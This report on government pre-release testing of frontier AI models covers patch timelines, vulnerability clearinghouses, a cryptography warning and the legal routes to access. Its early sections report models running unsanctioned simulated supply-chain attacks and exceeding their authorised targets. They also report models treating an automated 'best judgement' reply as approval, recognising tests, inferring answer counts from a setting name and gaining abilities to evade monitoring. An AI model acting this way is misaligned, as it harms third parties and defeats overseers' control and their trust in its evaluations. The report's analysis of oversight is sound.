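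GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Completion rates reflect skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail. But the institute found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the other two models.

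Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can explain only part of the behaviour.

The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results may be right, because a model can stay within its limits in one setting and exceed them in another. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figure for Astra would have had a much more reassuring picture.

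The simulation did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Socket reports that the accompanying system card described independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools, but it attributed this to its experience of using the model internally, so the effect of the government test is unclear.

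The card also includes UK AISI's assessment of how well overseers could follow Astra's reasoning. One test measured a model's time horizon, the length of maths problem it can solve half the time without writing out its working. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model did so. The institute also did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent. OpenAI's own tests also indicated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company published that conclusion and released the model.

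### What only a government could find

None of these published results clearly depended on secret information. A private company helped to build Zero Energy, and SecureBio received a helpful-only copy of GPT-6 Astra for its biological tests. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI, the developer, gave the first public warning about the model's cyber abilities on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based the warning on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

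A government has a clear advantage over private evaluators when testers need classified knowledge to mark a model's answers. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work, for example, testers may need information that a private evaluator has no right to see. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, but governments are unlikely to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much such tests add.

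The NCSC's part in Zero Energy falls in between. Its reviewers looked for weaknesses in the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI. That made the models' success more informative, because the route was not obvious to experienced defenders. Skilled private reviewers could have done the same check, but would have lacked the NCSC's authority to turn the result into national advice.

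Much of the value of government testing may therefore lie in its independence. UK AISI can run competing companies' models through the same range and publish a comparison that the companies don't control. An independent private evaluator could do this too if developers gave it the same access.

### Why a result can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes the situation is real. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its September simulation. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects someone is watching, or worse if it thinks the people it deals with are fictional. In July a Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub, the website where developers share code, was probably "genuinely real", but it appears to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK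 cyber test*.

The signs of a test are hard to hide. In April 2026 UK AISI reported placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed environment. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of their work. Even a small clue can spoil a result. OpenAI decided to retire a biology test partly because some unfinished versions of its models had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a software setting.

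Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that when models detect evaluations, they weaken oversight in a way that even full access to their weights and training records does not solve. He offers his wider conclusions as hypotheses because he compared only six governance arrangements and made all the ratings himself. Detection does more damage to tests of how a model chooses to behave, and to any result that rests on a model's failure, than to tests in which a model demonstrates a capability. A model that takes over a network without cheating has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

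A model can also fail a test for a reason the test was not meant to measure. In April, Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range for testing attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The attempt therefore provided little evidence of how well the model can attack such equipment.

The tested version of a model can also differ from the released one. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's safeguards, so its result describes what someone who got past those safeguards might be able to do, not what an ordinary customer can do. A model's abilities can grow after the test if users give it better tools, more computing power or further training. UK AISI calls its Zero Energy results a minimum, and OpenAI treats its own capability scores the same way.

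## How early access can improve preparedness

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them. Testers have to warn a person or agency with the power to respond. Whoever they warn then needs a countermeasure, such as a software patch, and has to get it to the people at risk before attackers gain the ability the test revealed.

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can break into a widely used email server. They confirm the flaw and report it to the software's developer. The developer writes a patch, checks that it does not break anything else and publishes it, and thousands of organisations then decide when to install it. A government with early access controls the testing and reporting. It can also order its own departments to install the patch, as CISA does for US civilian agencies through binding operational directives, but it usually cannot write a patch for someone else's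 software or install one on a private hospital's machines.

### When a head start is long enough

Early access helps when defenders learn of a capability early enough to fix a weakness before attackers can use that capability.

In the United States, the lead time begins when a developer gives the government early access to a model. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, lets developers provide a covered frontier model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not set how long those partners have the model before general release, so this example assumes another 30 days, which puts general release on day 60. From that day, an attacker who gets past the model's safeguards can use its abilities. Other attackers must wait for an equally capable open-weight model. UK AISI has estimated that two leading open-weight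 models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The example counts this lag, roughly 120 to 210 days, from general release.

Repairs also take time, even for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws once a patch was available, and about 8% were still open after a year. The example adds an assumed week to confirm and report the flaw and an assumed 30 days to write and test the patch, so half of the affected systems are patched 92 days after defenders find the flaw.

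| When attackers can use the ability | Lead time with early access | Lead time without it | When half the systems are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of general release | 60 days | 0 days | 32 days too late with early access, 92 days too late without it |
| 4 months after release | 180 days | 120 days | 88 days early with it, 28 days early without it |
| 7 months after release | 270 days | 210 days | 178 days early with it, 118 days early without it |

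If safeguards fail on the first day, 60 days of early access cuts the typical system's exposure from 92 days to 32 but does not eliminate it. This case is realistic because UK AISI's specialists have got past the safeguards of every AI system they tested, although most criminals have less skill and the developer can close their accounts.

If attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, half the systems are patched in time with or without early access. Early access helps the slower organisations. With a four-month wait, organisations that install the patch within 83 days are safe anyway, and those that take between 83 and 143 days are safe only because of the head start. An organisation that still has not patched after a year is exposed in every row of the table.

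These figures overstate the benefit of early access in two ways. They hold only if testers find the flaw on the first day and tell the software's maker as soon as they confirm it. Each day that officials withhold a finding shortens the lead time by a day. The figures also count all 60 days as a benefit of government access, although the developer had the model first and could have warned the software's maker itself. The government adds at most its own 30 days, plus any flaws its testers find that the developer missed.

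Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Verizon report put the median time before mass exploitation of such flaws at five days, far less than the 55 days organisations needed to fix half of them. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by preparing before publication, for example by arranging for large operators to install the patch on the day it comes out. However, a patch fixes only one flaw, and the model can go on to find others.

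### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Models that find flaws quickly can leave software makers with more reports than they can check. Executive Order 14409 therefore told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cyber policy. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said that the clearinghouse would keep teams from duplicating work on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would "triage, prioritize and fix" them.

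ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a reporting channel that CISA opened in August. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that people have found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the rules for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker before telling the public, become cases in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for such disclosures. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle is meant to get confirmed findings to software makers, system operators and federal agencies faster.

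Better sorting speeds up only the early steps. If Gold Eagle cut the week of checking in the example above to one day, it would save six of the 92 days. It could save much more where duplicates would otherwise hold up a volunteer maintainer for weeks, or where an operator with a hundred patches to install needs to know which five are urgent. Outside experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with setting priorities.

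Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate, because the main protections for sharing information about cyber threats were authorised only until 30 September 2026, as The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* pointed out that summer.

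CISA has the closest links to the hospitals, utilities and local authorities that are slowest to patch. In October, a tester who found an urgent flaw in hospital software could send it to CISA through Gold Eagle. But Geller (2026) reported that month, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA had no visible part in the AI task force that the White House set up in the autumn to coordinate its response.

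### Early release to defenders

A program's maintainers are usually best placed to fix it, so an AI developer can speed up repairs by giving them the model directly. A maintainer who finds a flaw with it can start on the patch the same day, without going through a government. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and software maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview while the public had none. OpenAI has reserved its models' strongest cyber functions for approved security specialists.

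Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, has the most to gain from early access. Gold notes that it is used everywhere but that the volunteers who often maintain it may lack the time and money to secure it. In 2021, a critical bug in one open-source component left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. One patch from the component's maintainers could protect every product that contained it, once the products' owners installed the update. A bank with early access to a model can search its own systems for flaws, but it still depends on its suppliers for most of the repairs.

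The American order gives the government access before the partners. If the developer has already fixed the date of general release, each day of government-only access leaves maintainers one day less to write patches before release. If the date can move, the government's period of access delays everyone else, including maintainers, by the same amount. This sequence makes sense when officials need to decide whether the partners can be trusted with the model, or to protect a system whose weaknesses they cannot discuss. For ordinary commercial software, letting maintainers start at the same time as the government would be faster.

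Governments can also use frontier AI to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that officials running two pilot projects had found over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities with its help, according to NDTV Profit. The officials were also working to patch them faster. Because the government owns the systems, receives the findings and can order the repairs, there are about as few steps as possible between finding a vulnerability and fixing it.

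The announcement calls the 1,000 "potential", so it is unclear how many were real, how many were serious and how many the government has fixed. It also does not indicate that the pilots used unreleased models. If the pilots used models already on sale, they are evidence for buying good tools and employing people to act on the results, which any government can do without early access.

### What a few weeks can do in biology

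Biological threats cannot be patched like software, so if testers find that a model gives useful help with growing a virus, the quickest defence is to restrict the model. The developer can tighten the model's filters, as OpenAI did after UK AISI's reports in 2025, or delay its release.

A few weeks of early access is better suited to changing rules or software outside the model than to making a new product. For example, companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genes of dangerous organisms, and they can update the software that does this. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that toxins redesigned with AI had slipped past such tools. They had warned the suppliers privately before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A government with early warning could ask for a similar update,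 for stricter checks on customers, or for public-health laboratories to watch for particular unusual samples.

Vaccines take longer. Moderna gave the first volunteer its covid-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it in December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. That is still more than three times the American window, and it assumes the virus is already known. A capability test shows that a model can help with a kind of laboratory work, but it rarely shows which organism someone will choose, so vaccine makers would not know which one to target.

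Attackers are slower in biology too. An AI agent can begin a cyberattack minutes after someone gives it a target, while a person with good advice about a virus still needs materials, equipment and practice. This may lengthen the lead time by months, although nobody has published a reliable figure. In the United States, however, a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify for the 30-day window, because the order's threshold covers only cyber abilities. Officials would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to see it early.

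### When the danger is the model itself

An agent that acts against its operator's wishes can cause harm before any outside attacker obtains the model. The danger begins when the developer first lets an agent work with little supervision, perhaps months before release. Government access that starts 30 days before partners get the model may therefore start after the harm has occurred.

Defences have to be in place before an agent runs. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA aims to achieve this with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies use the term "control incident" only for breaches that nobody instructed, as the National Law Review explains. An agent that leaks files on its own initiative has caused a control incident, but the term does not cover a leak caused by an instruction that an outsider hid in a web page.

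The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires and should reach the internet only through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses. Operators should also assess the risks before a training run or test, set traps that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits, and keep agents away from the systems that monitor them. After an incident, they should stop the agent, pause similar ones, preserve the records, and check that the repaired controls would have caught the same behaviour, for example by replaying it.

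Under one item in the guidance, developers whose model breaks out of its limits during training should design the restart so that it doesn't reward the behaviour that led to the breakout or teach the model to do the same thing less visibly. Either may happen if they simply carry on training.

Almost all of this work falls to the organisation running the agents. The government becomes involved when the operator reports an incident to CAISI and the NSA, which the guidance encourages after any legally required report. Such a report could help other companies fix the same weakness. In the summer of 2026, configuration errors connected agents to the internet at both Irregular and a partner of Anthropic, and prompt notice of one error would have given others a reason to check their own settings. But a company may prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet. The National Law Review predicts that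 the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could put pressure even on companies that ignore the invitation to report.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and stored files secret and proves that software and signatures are genuine. Much of it depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve them. NIST has therefore published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish switching to it by 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

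Two sets of AI discoveries became public within days of each other. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published work in which an unreleased model had found a new theoretical attack on structured lattices, a family of mathematical objects behind some of the post-quantum standards. The company had first shared it with the US government and with outside cryptographers, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices. Britain's NCSC agreed that there was no immediate threat, because the attack needed computing power far beyond "any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*

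The second set remains secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that frontier AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports a US official's statement that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic published. HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* relays a Financial Times report that private breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning but did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA that protects many websites and banks. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid.

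Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing. He told one questioner to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). The NSA does not go that far in its guidance. It tells operators of classified and military networks to remove several common methods, but Matishak and Martin point out that none of these was approved for such networks, and that the agency does not describe any of them as broken. The NSA also accepts a stronger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

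The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" in its own statement. The same day, it said in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two assessments. CNA reports that members of the White House task force met companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord on 3 December, and that both sides repeated the joint statement's calmer wording.

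Little is known about how officials reached that assessment. The joint statement attributes it to the agencies "in consultation with these technology companies", so the assessment draws at least partly on what the discoverers told them. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA had also spent months testing cryptographic standards with its own AI tools, according to HeadTopics. Neither statement explains how much the assessment relied on those tests, how much computing power an attack would need, or which systems the government examined. The conclusion was restated at the meeting on 3 December, but the White House's account of the meeting includes no new evidence for it.

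Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested to ITPro how both statements could be true. In his view, the joint statement is about whether anyone can read well-protected messages today, while the NSA was responding to adversaries who collect encrypted messages now and keep them until they can decrypt them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The agencies have not confirmed this explanation.

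A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps calculate the second danger. If the years that data must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the old encryption exceed the years until someone can break that encryption, some of the data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret. Britain advises organisations to complete early migration by January 2031, about four years after the warning. An organisation that only just meets that date and handles records that must stay secret for ten years needs its old encryption to hold until about 2041.

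A month's head start hardly matters in a four-year migration, and nothing can protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The warning was useful mainly because a countermeasure already existed and many organisations had been slow to adopt it. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

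Secrecy about the weakness limited what defenders could do with the warning. Operators who do not know which cryptographic method is vulnerable cannot decide what to replace first, and HeadTopics reports that technology companies were pressing the government for more detail. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low. Publishing the attack could have done more damage, since attackers would have learned it long before most organisations could change their systems. Officials might have named the affected methods without describing the attack, although even that would have shown rival code-breakers where to look.

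The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptographic research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report covered in Lausson's (2026) *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*. A pause could lengthen the lead time if no one else is close to the same discovery, but it could also shorten it, because researchers who stop looking for weaknesses can't find them before others do. AI may also reveal better ways to protect data, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

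### Has early access prevented harm?

No published case shows an attack that failed because a government had tested a model before its release. Good evidence shows that testers found problems and that developers fixed some of them. The closest case is OpenAI's fix of a specific flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, but nobody has shown that an attacker would have found the flaw first.

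The cryptography warning pushed organisations towards a defence, but no one has reported an attack that it stopped. The warning also came from discoveries that the companies volunteered, not from a government test. The British pilots have produced a count of possible flaws. Even a count of repairs would be little evidence of Gold Eagle's effect without knowing how many software makers would have made the same repairs after a private report.

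Prevention is hard to observe, so the lack of a proven case does not show that access is useless. Governments could collect better evidence than they have published so far by recording when testers found each flaw, when the maker received the report, when the patch appeared and when half of the affected systems had it. If criminals later exploited the same flaw, investigators could compare organisations that had installed the patch early with similar ones that had not. A much lower rate of break-ins among the early group would be evidence of prevented harm, provided that the group was not already better defended.

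To credit early access specifically, the government would also have to show that it made its finding before the developer did. This may be the hardest part to prove, because companies now test their models extensively and warn software makers directly.

### Objections and replies

The Congressional Research Service warns that the American review may be too short to identify the risks. Patches and vaccines also take longer to finish than the 30-day window allows, but some useful work fits easily within it. A developer can change a filter in a day, and officials can use the month to find the right engineers, prepare a joint announcement and warn the operators who will have to act first. A longer window would give testers more time but would also keep the model from defenders for longer. Releasing it to more defenders in stages lengthens the lead time without that drawback.

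Failure to act on findings is a more basic problem, because more time does not solve it. A software maker may ignore a flaw that a government reports, and a water company with one overworked technician may be unable to respond to an urgent notice. Deadlines help with the software maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details, and a government could set similar deadlines. Testing more models will not give the water company the money, staff or supplier-installed updates it needs.

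Gathering findings in one place also creates a target. The Congressional Research Service notes that sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A clearinghouse holds information about unrepaired flaws, which an intruder would want. SC Media reports that the administration had not specified at the launch how it would protect this information. Officials can reduce the danger by passing each report to the software's maker quickly, restricting who can read it and deleting the technical details once most users have the patch. Leaving the findings with developers would not remove the risk, since thieves can break into companies too. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group, told CBS News that AI companies need to protect their models "like the national security assets they've become".

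Government testing may also reassure people too much. A hospital manager who hears that officials have examined a model, or that there is no "immediate and widespread" threat, may put off an upgrade that would have prevented a break-in. Testers can lower this risk by publishing what they looked for, how long they had and what they could not test, so that nobody assumes a model is safe because the tests found no problems. A classified assessment leaves out most of that information. Officials can still pair a reassuring conclusion with a deadline for action, as the NCSC did when it told organisations not to worry about their bank accounts but to complete early migration by January 2031.

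## The legal routes by which governments get access

The United States and Britain get early access to models through agreements that developers can decline. The European Union and China have binding rules, but neither set is mainly a way for officials to test a model's dangerous abilities before release.

| Route | Who gives access | To what | When | Confidentiality | After a refusal or a bad result |
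|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | Developers that sign | Major new models | Before and after release | Set by each agreement | No legal penalty, and no power to block release |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Developers that volunteer | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Required, with details left to an unpublished framework | No penalty or blocking power in the order |
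| UK AISI | Developers that agree | Whatever each developer agrees to supply | Usually shortly before release | Mostly set by agreement | No legal penalty, and no power to block release |
| EU AI Act | Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Documents, then the model itself | Mainly after the model reaches the market | A legal duty on officials and experts | Fines, compulsory fixes, restriction or recall |
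| China's assessment and filing | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public | An assessment report, test materials and the service | Before public launch | A legal duty on officials | No lawful launch, or an order to correct or suspend the service |

### The CAISI agreements

The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other frontier companies and did not provide for informing the public about the tests. According to Axios, the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and related research. OpenAI and Anthropic now work under updated memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend but which courts usually can't enforce.

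No law penalises a developer for not submitting its models to the government. In late June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit them, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta's absence mattered because it had published the weights of several earlier models.

If a test goes badly, CAISI can warn the developer and other agencies. It has no statutory power to delay the release.

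### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409 set up a second voluntary route, which has four steps and covers only models with strong cyber abilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it in consultation with the White House and NIST.

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
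2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

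Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. If it never asks, it faces no penalty under the order. The NSA could still test the model once it was on sale, but would have lost the chance to test it earlier.

The government's early-access period of up to 30 days ends when other trusted partners get the model, before its public release. News summaries often leave out the partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes companies sharing models with the government before public release, which can suggest that the period lasts until then. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the period correctly. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government five days would still be within the order's terms.

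Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argues that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create such a system, and that the order cites no such statute. Even a new law might face constitutional objections.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order nevertheless creates a government benchmark for recognising a dangerous model, which a compulsory system would need. Congress could later attach legal duties to that benchmark.

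The order makes access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and use, but leaves the content of those rules to the framework. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its own agreement or on other laws.

### From the May draft to the August framework

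President Trump had a similar order ready in May 2026 but withdrew it on 21 May, according to the opinion site American Courant. Earlier that month the administration was reportedly considering preclearance of new models. American Courant does not give the draft's terms, so it is unclear from its account whether the June order was a retreat from compulsory review.

A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the text, the measures used in the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns. The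 order is therefore the best public guide to how the route works, although the framework may add conditions.

The risk a developer takes by refusing is less clear in practice than on paper. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the limited preview and the Commerce Department's use of export controls two weeks earlier to force Anthropic to suspend two models, and concludes that the government now licenses frontier models without a law. The think tank is left-leaning and strongly opposes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view.

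Neither piece shows that OpenAI would have faced export controls if it had refused. The request also predates the framework, so it does not show how officials apply it. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so its consent is weak evidence that developers feel free to refuse.

The White House's separate AI accord does not appear to widen government access. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment involves giving officials access to a model.

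### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Several proposals would make voluntary testing mandatory, but they differ on who would do it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft they published in June. The bill would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce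 secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop work on a model, which neither the CAISI agreements nor the executive order allows. Private organisations would carry out the regular reviews. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December.

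Senators were negotiating their own bill that month. One possible provision would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

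Some proposals would involve the government more directly in testing. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for regulation that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, and the department could ask for the code, the training data and the weights.

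Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. Under it, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

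Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but officials might struggle to prove that a harm was imminent before anyone had used the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### What three American states require

The FRONTIER Act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports, and neither law gives state officials access to the models themselves.

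Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits. An auditor may need to examine a model, but legal summaries of the law mention no right for state officials to run the model themselves.

### Britain's access by consent

No British statute entitles UK AISI to test a model. The institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator, so its staff have to ask each developer for access and negotiate which versions they will get, with which tools and for how long. In July 2024 the government announced plans to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the institute's access still depends on developers' consent.

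The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They are not legally binding and cover cooperation in general, not the terms of each test. Confidentiality therefore depends largely on what the two sides agree. The country's freedom of information law offers some further protection by letting officials withhold information that a company gave in confidence or whose release would harm its commercial interests.

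Developers have reasons to grant access voluntarily, since they get free testing by skilled specialists and can present the results as independent evidence. Voluntary cooperation can also be unusually open. OpenAI and Anthropic shared details of their filters, whereas a company answering a legal demand might hand over only what the law required.

Because this arrangement relies on consent, UK AISI could not compel access when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it the model first. The institute could not fine the company or take it to court, and could only test the model after release. Relying on consent also leaves Britain exposed to pressure from elsewhere, since the US government reportedly asked American developers that month to let its own agencies test first. After a bad result, the institute can urge the developer to make changes and the NCSC can warn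 the public, but these agreements don't give either the power to hold back a release.

### The European Union's power to demand a model

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these companies through its AI Office. The Commission's powers increase in four stages.

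Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a company for documents and other information to check whether it is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the time allowed and the fines for refusing. The company must then provide access.

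The Act mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. An implementing regulation requires the European Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the regulation's starting date as 10 August 2026.

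According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the regulation allowed the Commission to use such a request to require access through APIs, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Together, these would give officials white-box access.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The draft implementing regulation set criteria for their independence and allowed safeguards to keep their work confidential, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The AI Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, including source code.

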